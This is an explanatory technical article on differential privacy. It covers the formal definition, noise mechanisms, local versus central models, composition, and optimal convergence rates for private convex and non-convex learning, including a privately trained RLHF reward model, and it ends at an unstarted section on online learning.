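# How prediction accuracy falls as differential privacy gets stronger

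## What differential privacy promises and how accuracy is measured

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006, and its users include Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau. An algorithm meets the limit by using randomness, most often by adding noise to its results, which makes them less accurate. A number called epsilon sets how strict the limit is. A smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. The loss of accuracy at a given epsilon depends heavily on how much data there is and on who adds the noise.

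Suppose a clinic uses its own records to predict each type of patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month, and publishes the predictions. It has records for 40 women over 60 with heart failure, 12 of whom came back, so it publishes 30.0% for that group. One more woman joins the group, and the next published figure is 31.7%. Anyone who knows that she was the only newcomer can tell that she came back, because otherwise the figure would have fallen to 29.3%.

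Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack and explain why the obvious defences fail. Allowing only questions about large groups does not help, because someone can ask how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and work out Mr X's status from the two answers. Refusing to answer the second question can itself reveal information. Deleting names also fails. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymised" data by matching sex, zip code and date of birth against a voter list she bought for $20. If the clinic had added a few percentage points of random noise to both of its figures, a reader could not tell whether the rise came from the new patient or from the noise.

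### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in the data of one person. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the clinic's case, D contains the new patient's record and D′ does not. Her record can raise the probability of anything the clinic might publish by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the same bound applies to how far her record can lower that probability. The factor is about 1.1 at epsilon 0.1, about 2.7 at epsilon 1 and about 22,000 at epsilon 10. It also limits how reliably an attacker can tell D from D′. At epsilon 0, with δ = 0, the output is perfectly private but useless because it cannot depend on the data.

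The guarantee is called pure DP when δ = 0 and approximate DP when δ is above 0. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe δ as a margin of error, which practitioners often set far below 1/n for a dataset of n people. They keep it this small because an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, still satisfies approximate DP. A clinic with 10,000 patients and a δ of 0.001 could therefore expose about ten complete records each time it ran such an algorithm.

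An epsilon also means little without its delta. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example that starts from a single guarantee in a variant called zero-concentrated DP. Converted to the formula above, that guarantee gives the same algorithm an epsilon of 1.45 at a delta of 10⁻², or 4.39 at a delta of 10⁻²⁰.

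The definition does not protect people from conclusions about the population. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but would have been just as badly off without taking part. Accurate prediction and DP can coexist because a good model likewise relies on patterns that remain when any one patient's data is removed.

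### What counts as one change

How much of a person's data differential privacy (DP) protects depends on the privacy unit, which is whatever a single change between neighbouring datasets covers. The unit may be one event, one text sequence or everything from one user. Near and Darais imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, DP hides whether that customer bought 610 lattes or 611. An attacker may still learn that the customer bought hundreds, because datasets that differ by hundreds of sales are not neighbours. If the unit is the user, two datasets are neighbours however much that customer's purchases differ between them, so the guarantee covers all of the customer's purchases.

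Systems with the same epsilon but different units give different protection, and protecting a larger unit lowers accuracy. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of a taxi dataset in which one person may take up to ten trips. At the same epsilon, protecting single trips takes a tenth of the noise needed to protect people. A data holder who wants user-level protection usually caps each person's contribution, for instance by keeping a random ten of their events, and then adds noise in proportion to the cap. Lowering the cap reduces the noise but discards more data.

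The word "differ" has a smaller ambiguity. Some authors define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one record, others by replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with a given epsilon under the first definition has at most twice that epsilon under the second.

### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the quantity to be published, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible datasets, so it does not depend on the data the clinic holds. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, and an average over n people, with values between 0 and 100, has sensitivity 100/n.

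The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer f(D) and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero whose density at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/b). The scale b is Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity, and the standard deviation is √2 · Δ/ε. The proof that this gives pure DP takes one line. For any published value t, the ratio of its densities under D and D′ is

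exp( ε · (|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|) / Δ )

and the difference in the inner bracket can never exceed |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^ε. Fioretto and colleagues apply this to the average age of 10,000 people. At epsilon 0.5 the scale is 0.02 years, and the noise stays within about 0.06 years 95% of the time.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and gives approximate DP. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the usual noise variance as 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε², which the standard proof covers for epsilon below 1. For a single number, Gaussian noise is a worse choice than Laplace noise because its standard deviation is about 3.4 times as large at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

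The Gaussian mechanism adds less noise than the Laplace mechanism to long lists of numbers, because it measures sensitivity by straight-line distance, while the Laplace mechanism adds up the changes in all the entries. If one person can shift each of d averages by 1/n, the Laplace noise on each average grows in proportion to d and the Gaussian noise in proportion to √d. Gaussian noise is smaller from 12 entries onwards, and with 100 entries it is about a third the size of Laplace noise. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so private training uses Gaussian noise.

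### Who adds the noise

Both mechanisms as described belong to the central model, in which a trusted data holder collects the raw data and adds noise once, to the result. This allows the least noise for a given epsilon, but NIST notes that distrust of whoever collects the data is often the reason for wanting DP. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so nobody else sees the true values, and anyone who breaks into the server finds only noisy reports.

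Randomised response, the oldest local method, predates DP by four decades. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. In the common coin-toss version, a respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. A person with the embarrassing trait says yes with probability 3/4 and a person without it with probability 1/4, so anyone who says yes can deny having the trait. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the procedure satisfies DP with epsilon equal to ln 3, or about 1.1.

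For a general epsilon, each person reports the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite otherwise. The probability of a true report is 73% at epsilon 1 and 50.25%, almost a coin toss, at epsilon 0.01. An analyst who knows these probabilities can correct the total for the expected number of false answers, which makes the estimate right on average. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, point out a strength of the method: the same reports can be used to estimate the share of yes answers in any subgroup, with no further loss of privacy.

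### Repeated releases

A clinic that updates its predictions every month publishes many outputs from overlapping data, and the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining them, outputs with epsilons ε₁, …, ε_k together satisfy DP with epsilon ε₁ + … + ε_k. Twelve monthly releases at epsilon 0.1 therefore have a total epsilon of 1.2. The rule still holds when each question depends on earlier answers, as in most learning algorithms. It also holds across institutions, so if two hospitals each publish at epsilon 1, a patient of both has a guarantee of epsilon 2, even if neither hospital knows about the other's study.

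Under composition, privacy losses accumulate across outputs from the same data, so epsilon can serve as a privacy budget, a limit on the total loss. A data holder sets this limit in advance and stops answering when the next answer would exceed it.

Adding up is pessimistic when there are many releases, because the random losses partly cancel. Advanced composition exploits this at the price of a small delta. For k releases, each with pure DP at epsilon ε, the total is at most

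ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

When epsilon is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with √k instead of k. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the total epsilon for a hundred releases at epsilon 0.1 is 10 under the basic rule and about 5.9 under the advanced one. For ten thousand releases at epsilon 0.01, the totals are 100 and about 5.8. But for only ten releases at epsilon 0.1, the basic rule gives a better bound, 1 instead of 1.6.

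Post-processing, meaning any computation that uses only the private output and not the raw data, does not weaken the guarantee. The clinic can round its figures or clip them to lie between 0 and 100%. If it has trained a model with DP, it can also make a million predictions with that model without using any more of the privacy budget, though retraining the model on the records would use more.

### Excess loss and regret

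Researchers measure the accuracy of a learning system in two main ways, according to whether it learns once or keeps learning as it acts. For a model trained once on a fixed dataset the measure is excess loss. A loss function scores each prediction, for example by its squared distance from the truth. Write L(θ) for the average loss of model θ on new cases from the same population. The excess loss of a trained model θ̂ is

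L(θ̂) − min over θ of L(θ)

where the minimum runs over all models in the class, such as all linear models. Subtracting it removes the error that no amount of data could cure. If half of all heart failure patients come back for reasons that the records do not contain, every model will predict them badly, and privacy is not to blame.

Regret measures how well a system makes repeated decisions. It is the system's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. When the system collects rewards instead, regret is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the system's total reward. Suppose the clinic must choose between phoning and texting each of 1,000 patients about an appointment. Phoning everyone, the better fixed choice, would have brought in 600 patients. An algorithm that started with no information about which method worked better texted many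 patients before settling on phoning and brought in 570, so its regret is 30. Adding noise for privacy increases regret because the algorithm takes longer to identify the better method.

Neither number is enough to judge whether a result is good enough for its purpose. Near and Darais distinguish accuracy, which is how close a result is to the true value, from utility, which is how useful it is for a particular purpose. An inaccurate figure can still be adequate for showing that two groups differ if the difference is large.

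### The average of 10,000 answers

The simplest learning problem shows how accuracy falls as privacy gets stronger. A survey asks one yes/no question of n = 10,000 people, picked at random from a large population, to estimate p, the population's share of yes answers. The loss of a constant prediction θ is its average squared distance from a new person's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The best possible θ is p, and any other θ has an excess loss of exactly (θ − p)². The squared error of the survey's estimate is therefore also its excess loss.

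Even without differential privacy, the estimate is uncertain because a different sample would give a different average. The standard deviation of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point.

In the central model, changing one answer moves the average by 1/n = 0.0001, so the Laplace noise has standard deviation √2/(nε). At epsilon 1 this is 0.00014, about 35 times smaller than the sampling error. At epsilon 0.01 it is 0.014, nearly three times larger than the sampling error. The noise and the sampling error are equal near epsilon 0.028. Values above that point form the low-privacy regime, where sampling error dominates and the privacy guarantee adds little error. Values below it form the high-privacy regime, where the noise dominates and halving epsilon nearly doubles the total error.

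Randomised response adds noise to each report separately. After the correction for false answers, this noise contributes a standard deviation of √(e^ε/n)/(e^ε − 1) to the average. That is 0.0096 at epsilon 1, twice the sampling error, and 1.0 at epsilon 0.01. An estimate with a standard deviation of 1.0 is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

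| Epsilon | Laplace noise alone (central) | Total error, central | Total error, randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0050 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0052 | 0.10 |
| 0.028 | 0.0051 | 0.0071 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 1.0 |

*Standard deviations for n = 10,000 and p = 0.5, where sampling error is largest. Totals include the sampling error of 0.005.*

Because the sources of error are independent, their squares add. At p = 0.5 the expected excess loss is

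- central model: 1/(4n) + 2/(n²ε²)
- local model, for small epsilon: 1/(4n) + about 1/(nε²)

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the error from the noise added for privacy. In the central model the second term has n² in the denominator, so it shrinks faster than the first as data accumulate. When the survey grows from 10,000 people to a million, the central noise at epsilon 0.01 falls a hundredfold, to 0.00014, while the sampling error falls only tenfold, to 0.0005. The epsilon at which the two are equal drops from 0.028 to 0.0028. In the local model both terms shrink at the same rate, so more data doesn't reduce the privacy noise relative to the sampling error. The noise of randomised response matches the sampling error at an epsilon of about 1.8, whatever the size of the survey. Getting the total error down to 0.005 at epsilon 0.01 takes about 34,000 people in the central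 model and about 400 million with randomised response.

Better algorithms would not reduce these errors much. For the central model, *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) proves a lower bound on the error of any private estimate of a mean and shows that a linear estimate with Laplace noise almost reaches it. For the local model, *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) proves that when each person holds d numbers and epsilon is below 1, the smallest achievable squared error in estimating their means across n people scales as d²/(nε²). With d = 1, this matches the rate of randomised response. Without privacy the error scales as d/n, so local privacy increases it by a factor that scales as d/ε², which grows with the number of values each person holds.

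*Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a short argument for why the gap between local and central accuracy is so general. Suppose each of n people randomises their own data at some ε, and a trusted party then shuffles the reports so that nobody can tell whose is whose. Shuffling strengthens the guarantee to roughly ε/√n in the central model. If a task, such as counting the yes answers, has central-model error of at least order 1/ε, then its error at the stronger guarantee must be at least of order √n/ε. Shuffling does not alter a count, so the local method must have at least that much error even without it. The argument covers any table with one row per person where row order is irrelevant. It does not carry over to networks, where the same paper gives a local method for one task, estimating the size of a clique, whose error matches the central model's 1/ε.

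The central model also has a minimum useful epsilon, roughly 1/n for a dataset of n people. Changing the records of k people can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(kε), so if epsilon is far below 1/n, even replacing the whole dataset barely changes the output probabilities. Dwork and colleagues conclude that no useful statistic is possible there. For 10,000 people the minimum is around 0.0001. The Laplace formula is consistent with this, since at that epsilon it gives the noise on the average a standard deviation of 1.4.

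## Convergence rates for learning from a fixed dataset

A convergence rate is how fast a learning algorithm's excess loss shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. At a rate of 1/√n, for example, four times as much data halves the excess loss. Researchers usually leave out constant factors, so the survey average's excess loss in the central model, 1/(4n) + 2/(n²ε²), has a rate of 1/n + 1/(n²ε²). Only the second term depends on ε, and the low-privacy and high-privacy regimes meet where the two terms are equal.

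The survey estimated a single number, but a model that predicts hospital readmission from 1,000 facts about each patient has about 1,000 adjustable numbers, and noise added for privacy disturbs all of them. The count of adjustable numbers is the dimension, d. For convex losses, researchers know almost exactly how the excess loss depends on d, n and epsilon together. A loss is convex if its graph over all possible models is bowl-shaped, so going downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest loss. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not. For some other classes of rules, no private algorithm can learn them, however large n is.

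### Noisy gradient descent, step by step

The gradient of a loss is a list of d slopes, one for each of the model's adjustable numbers. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the model a small step against it. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version that adds random noise at every step. This version is close to DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which also clips gradients by shortening any single record's gradient that exceeds a preset length. The 2019 analysis needs no clipping because it assumes that no record's gradient is longer than a known length G. It also assumes that the allowed models lie within a distance R of the origin, that epsilon is at most 1 and that δ is at most 1/n².

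In each of T steps, the algorithm picks a batch of b records at random, averages their gradients, adds independent normal noise to each of the d slopes and moves the model by the result times a step size η. If the model has left the allowed region, the algorithm returns it to the nearest allowed point. At the end it outputs the average of the models from all T steps. The noise on each slope has variance

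σ² = 8 · T · G² · ln(1/δ) / (n²ε²)

The factor of T comes from composition. Each step is another release, so the standard deviation of the noise must grow with √T to keep the total epsilon fixed. The n² comes from the random sampling of batches. One record can shift the average of a small batch by 2G/b, which is much more than G/n, but a given record is in the batch with a probability of only about b/n, and an attacker does not know whether it is. That uncertainty strengthens the privacy guarantee enough to make up for the larger shift, provided that b is at least about n · √(ε/(4T)).

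The next quantity is the error on the training records themselves. Bassily and colleagues bound the expected excess loss there by

R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ησ²d

The first term reflects the model's remaining distance from the optimum, and it falls as the algorithm takes more steps. The second is the error from taking steps of finite size along gradients computed on random batches, which occurs even without privacy. The third is the error from the noise added for privacy. It contains d because the algorithm adds separate noise to each of the d components of the gradient.

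A model with low loss on the training records may still have high loss on new cases. The usual approach bounds the gap between the two losses for every allowed model at once, but for some convex problems that gap is as large as √(d/n), which makes the bound useless when d is close to n. Bassily and colleagues use stability instead. They compare two runs of the algorithm on datasets that differ in one record, with the same noise and the same random choices in both. On average, the losses of the two final models on any case differ by at most ηG²T/n. An algorithm whose output depends this little on any one record cannot have closely fitted the peculiarities of its training data, and by a standard lemma the same quantity bounds the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data.

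More steps reduce the training error but make the algorithm less stable, and they also require more noise. With the step size η = R/(G√T), the training error and the stability gap add up to

RG · [ 1/√T + √T · ( 1/n + 8d · ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²) ) ]

The first term falls with T and the second rises, so the best T is roughly the reciprocal of the inner bracket. The paper sets T to the smaller of n/8 and ε²n²/(32d · ln(1/δ)), and obtains an expected excess loss on new data of at most

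10 · RG · max( 1/√n , √(d · ln(1/δ))/(εn) )

Stronger privacy therefore means fewer training steps. With a million records, d = 1,000 and a δ of 10⁻¹², the formula gives 125,000 steps at epsilon 1 and about 11,300 at epsilon 0.1. With 10,000 records and a δ of 10⁻⁸, it gives about 170 steps at epsilon 1 and fewer than two at epsilon 0.1, so training hardly changes the model.

No private algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The 1/√n term is a lower bound even without privacy. For the other term, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that any private algorithm has an excess loss of order √d/(εn) on some training set. The 2019 paper extends that result to new data by treating any training set as the whole population and drawing n records from it at random with replacement. A private algorithm that did well on new data from this population would also do well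 on the original training set, which would contradict the 2014 result. The same record may be drawn several times, which weakens the privacy guarantee by a factor of order ln(1/δ), so the upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors.

### How large the two terms are

The table leaves out the constants and RG, and takes d = 1,000.

| Records | δ | Epsilon | Statistical term | Privacy term |
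|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0136 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.136 |

The two terms are equal when epsilon is √(d · ln(1/δ)/n). With a million records, this value is about 0.17, so an epsilon of 1 is well within the low-privacy regime. With 10,000 records, it is about 1.4, and every epsilon the theorem covers is in the high-privacy regime. In that regime, the rate depends on epsilon and n only through their product εn, apart from the logarithm, so a data holder who halves epsilon can keep the same accuracy with about twice as many records. Reducing the privacy term to 0.01 at an epsilon of 0.1 takes about 155,000 records.

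### Training records and new cases

Privacy seemed to reduce accuracy more before 2019, partly because most work measured excess loss on the training set. Without a privacy constraint, an algorithm can reduce this excess to zero by finding the model with the lowest training loss. A private algorithm's excess loss is therefore due entirely to privacy. It is of order √d/(εn), so it grows with d however large n is.

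On new cases, even a non-private algorithm has an excess loss of order 1/√n because it learns from a sample rather than the whole population. For convex losses with bounded gradients, this error does not grow with d. The error from privacy noise does grow with d, but the leading rate remains 1/√n as long as the privacy term is smaller. With a million records at epsilon 1, quadrupling d from 1,000 to 4,000 doubles the excess loss from privacy on the training set, from 0.00017 to 0.00033, while the 1/√n term on new cases stays at 0.001.

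Earlier bounds on the error for new data were weaker. The best, from the 2014 paper, was of order d^(1/4)/√n or √d/(εn), whichever is larger. If d grows in proportion to n, as it often does when analysts with more data fit larger models, that bound falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

The 2019 algorithm was accurate but slow, needing on the order of a billion gradient computations for a million records, compared with a million for the best non-private method. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, removed that difference for smooth losses, meaning losses whose slopes change gradually. One of their methods splits the data into pieces of n/2, n/4, n/8 records and so on, and runs ordinary gradient descent on each piece in turn. It adds noise only to the model at the end of each piece, then starts the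 next piece from that noisy model, with smaller steps and less noise. Because each record belongs to only one piece, privacy losses do not accumulate across steps. Feldman and colleagues conclude that when d is at most n and epsilon is constant, privacy worsens neither the convergence rate nor the computing time.

### How the problem changes the rate

A convex loss can be almost flat near its minimum, which makes the best model hard to locate. A strongly convex loss rises at least as fast as the square of the distance from the best model. Feldman and colleagues give a nearly linear-time algorithm for this case with a rate of 1/n + d/(ε²n²), up to logarithms. Each term is the square of its counterpart in the general convex rate. With 10,000 records and the ln(1/δ) factor included, the terms are 0.0001 and 0.00018 at epsilon 1. Both are far smaller than in the general case, but they are equal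 at the same epsilon, because squaring equal numbers leaves them equal. The survey average is the one-dimensional case of this rate.

Su, Hu and Wang (2021), in *Faster Rates of Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, filled in the ground between the two cases. They assume that the loss rises at least as fast as the distance from the best model raised to some power r, and obtain

( 1/√n + √(d · ln(1/δ))/(εn) )^(r/(r−1))

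up to logarithms, for r of 2 or more. At r = 2 the exponent is 2, which gives the strongly convex rate. As r grows the bottom of the bowl flattens and the exponent falls towards 1, the general convex case. They also prove that the privacy part is the best possible. Under pure DP, d replaces √(d · ln(1/δ)) in the formula. For the general convex problem with a million records and d = 1,000, pure DP thus moves the crossing from epsilon 0.17 to epsilon 1.

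The dependence on d can almost disappear when the best model is sparse, meaning that it relies on few of the available features. Analysts encourage sparsity by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, which is called an ℓ1 bound. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that under this bound the optimal rate for convex losses in general is √(log d/n) + √d/(εn), up to logarithms, but that for smooth losses the privacy term can be as low as (log d/(εn))^(2/3). At each step, their algorithm for smooth losses moves towards one of the 2d corners of the ℓ1 region, chosen by a noisy selection that favours the steepest descent. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to add noise to all d slopes, and the error from privately picking one of 2d options grows with log d. For 10,000 people, a million features and epsilon 1, the statistical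 term is about 0.037, and the privacy term is 0.1 in the general case and 0.012 for smooth losses.

Losses with a kink, such as absolute error, are not smooth, but Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2021) showed in *Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization* that many of them still avoid the √d factor. If the loss depends on a person's features only through the model's score for that person, as in most regression and classification with linear models, the rate under the ℓ1 constraint is √(log d/(εn)).

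The choice of privacy unit also changes the rate. Suppose n users hold m records each, and DP must protect all of a user's records together. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, lists the best rate for bounded gradients as 1/√(nm) + √d/(εn√m). If DP protected only single records, the second term, which is due to privacy, would be √d/(εnm), so protecting users multiplies it by √m. With 10,000 users, 100 records each, d = 1,000 and ε = 1, the privacy term rises from 0.00003 to 0.0003, still below the statistical term of 0.001. The factor is √m rather than m because the average of a user's records varies less than a single record does. This holds when users' records come independently from the same distribution. In practice people differ, which weakens the accuracy result but not the privacy guarantee.

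Theory guarantees much less for non-convex losses. Finding the best model is often intractable even without privacy, so researchers aim only for a model near a stationary point, where no small change would lower the loss much. Such a model can still be poor. For smooth losses, Bassily, Guzmán and Menart bound the remaining slope by 1/n^(1/3) + d^(1/5)/(εn)^(2/5). With a million records, d = 1,000 and epsilon 1, the terms are 0.010 and 0.016. *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) reaches a privacy term of (√d/(εn))^(1/2), about 0.006 for the same numbers, in problems where training lowers the loss over one set of numbers while raising it over another. According to *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the optimal rates for ordinary non-convex training were still unknown. None of these figures is an excess loss,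 so estimating how much accuracy a neural network will lose requires experiments.

| Problem | Without privacy | Added by privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | 1/√n | √d/(εn) |
| Convex, pure DP | 1/√n | d/(εn) |
| Strongly convex | 1/n | d/(ε²n²) |
| Convex and smooth, ℓ1 bound | √(log d/n) | (log d/(εn))^(2/3) |
| Convex, n users with m records each | 1/√(nm) | √d/(εn√m) |
| Non-convex and smooth (remaining slope) | 1/n^(1/3) | d^(1/5)/(εn)^(2/5) |

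*Approximate DP unless stated. Constants and most logarithmic factors left out.*

### Reward models for language models

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply the strongly convex rate to a step in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, which may contain medical or other personal details. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developer uses the scores to train the language model. Cho and Sun train only the reward model with DP. Everything after that is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget. Their privacy unit is one comparison, including the prompt and both answers.

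The reward model is linear in d fixed features. With n comparisons, the steered model falls short of the best achievable one by at most d/n + d/(n²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Both terms are proportional to d, so they are equal at n = 1/ε² whatever the number of features. Beyond about 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1, or 10,000 at ε = 0.01, privacy no longer affects the rate.

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound, and the two bounds together divide the values of n and ε into three regimes. With five features (d = 5) and ε = 0.01, the boundaries between regimes are d/ε = 500 and 1/ε² = 10,000 comparisons. Above 10,000, statistical error determines the rate. Between 500 and 10,000, privacy determines it, and their algorithm is as good as any private algorithm can be. Below 500, their upper bound is higher than their lower bound, so the true rate is unknown. The middle regime exists only if ε is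 below 1/d. For a reward model with 1,000 features, that means below 0.001, which is stricter than almost anyone would choose.

As a practical rule, 1/ε² is too optimistic. In Cho and Sun's tests on synthetic data with seven features and 1,000 comparisons, the average shortfall was about 0.043 at epsilon 1 and 0.020 at epsilon 2. More than half of the error at epsilon 1 therefore came from privacy noise, even though 1,000 is a thousand times the predicted crossing of one comparison. The theorem omits a factor of ln(1/δ) and a constant for the curvature of the loss. When the features have a fixed total size, that curvature shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, so the constant contains part of the dependence on dimension. The experiments do support the general shape of the bound, since the gap between the curves for different epsilons narrowed as n grew.

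### When the error grows as 1/ε² and when as 1/ε

The optimal convex rate grows as 1/ε in the high-privacy regime, but a training run can do much worse if its settings do not suit the epsilon. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) compares DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which computes the same noisy gradient but uses only the sign of each component. DP-SignSGD therefore moves every parameter up or down by the same amount at each step.

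They first tuned both methods at one epsilon, then changed epsilon and kept the other settings fixed. The loss at which DP-SGD levels off then grows as 1/ε², while for DP-SignSGD it grows as 1/ε. The DP-SGD rate follows from the term ησ²d in the derivation above, because the noise variance σ² is proportional to 1/ε² and the step size η is fixed. In DP-SignSGD, large noise makes each sign more random, with a bias in the right direction that is proportional to epsilon, but it cannot make the steps larger. The model's random movement therefore stays the same size, while the pull toward the minimum weakens in proportion to epsilon. This weaker pull also makes DP-SignSGD slower as epsilon falls, whereas the speed of DP-SGD does not depend on epsilon.

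Once privacy noise dominates, cutting epsilon tenfold raises the final loss about a hundredfold for DP-SGD and tenfold for DP-SignSGD. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues checked this on three problems. On a quadratic loss, the measured losses matched their formulas. In logistic regression on IMDB film reviews and StackOverflow posts, the loss scaled as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, on both training and test data. DP-Adam, a private version of the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, behaved like DP-SignSGD.

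Even with fixed settings, DP-SGD reaches a lower loss than DP-SignSGD when the gradients in a batch vary little and epsilon is above a certain threshold. As the theory predicts, this threshold fell on IMDB when the batch size rose from 48 to 80.

The difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε disappears when the analyst retunes each method for every epsilon. The best step size for DP-SGD is proportional to epsilon, so ησ²d scales as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For DP-SignSGD, the best step size hardly depends on epsilon. Both methods then reach comparable losses, in theory and in the experiments. In one experiment, DP-SGD appeared to collapse at small epsilon because the list of candidate step sizes did not go low enough, and it caught up once the researchers added smaller ones. Some published reports of DP-SGD failing at small epsilon may likewise be due more to a poor step size than to the privacy requirement.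 Each trial of a setting on the private data uses some of the privacy budget, so a method that needs no new search has an advantage.

### What a worst-case rate leaves out

An optimal rate describes the best algorithm on the hardest data that the assumptions allow. A data holder cannot use it to calculate the loss of accuracy on one particular dataset, most obviously because it leaves out constants. The constant in the 2019 theorem is 10, which raises the bound for 10,000 records at epsilon 0.1 from 0.136 · RG to 1.36 · RG. No allowed model can have an excess loss above 2 · RG, so this guarantee is barely better than that for a model picked without looking at the data. At epsilon 0.05, the bound exceeds 2 · RG. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem does not prove that.

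The rates above scale with G, the longest gradient that any possible record could produce, but linear regression with unbounded features has no such maximum. Practitioners therefore clip gradients to a fixed length, which introduces a bias. Suppose 99 records have a gradient of 1 and one has a gradient of 101, so that the average is 2. Clipping at 10 lowers the average to 1.09, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct it. Clipping at 101 removes the bias but requires about ten times as much noise. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), a study of private training across many data holders, shows that for smooth non-convex losses, more steps shrink the slope only down to a floor that depends on the clipping bias and the noise.

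Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, derives the error under pure DP when gradients have no maximum length and only their k-th moment, the average of their length to the power k, is bounded. The privacy term is then (d/(εn))^(1−1/k), compared with d/(εn) for bounded gradients. With a million records, d = 1,000 and epsilon 1, it is 0.001 for bounded gradients, 0.006 for k = 4 and 0.03 for k = 2. The privacy term can thus vary by a factor of thirty at the same sample size and epsilon, depending on how often extreme records occur. Better clipping helps with part of the problem. Lowy's user-level paper estimates an average by first using half the users to get a rough private estimate. It then clips the other users' averages around that estimate instead of around zero, with a clipping radius that balances bias against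 noise.

Many optimal algorithms also need facts about the population in advance. Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2025), in *The Cost of Adaptation under Differential Privacy*, studied this for density estimation, which estimates the curve of how common each value is. The best method depends on how smooth the true curve is. Without privacy, an analyst can learn the smoothness from the data and still achieve the same rate for the curve as a whole. Under DP, Cai and colleagues prove that not knowing the smoothness increases the privacy term by a logarithmic factor that no method can avoid. For a curve with one derivative and 10,000 records in the central model, the factor is about 3, which moves the crossing from an epsilon of about 0.05 to about 0.14, with constants dropped.

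Real data can also be much easier than the worst case. Su and colleagues consider strongly convex problems in which the best model has a loss close to zero, meaning it predicts almost every outcome. For large enough n, the statistical term falls faster than 1/n, for instance as 1/n², while the privacy term stays at d · ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²). With a million records, d = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the statistical term is 10⁻⁶ on worst-case data, and privacy adds about 3% to it. The total excess loss is about 37 times smaller on the easier data, and nearly all of it comes from privacy.

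## Mistakes and regret when predictions are made round after round

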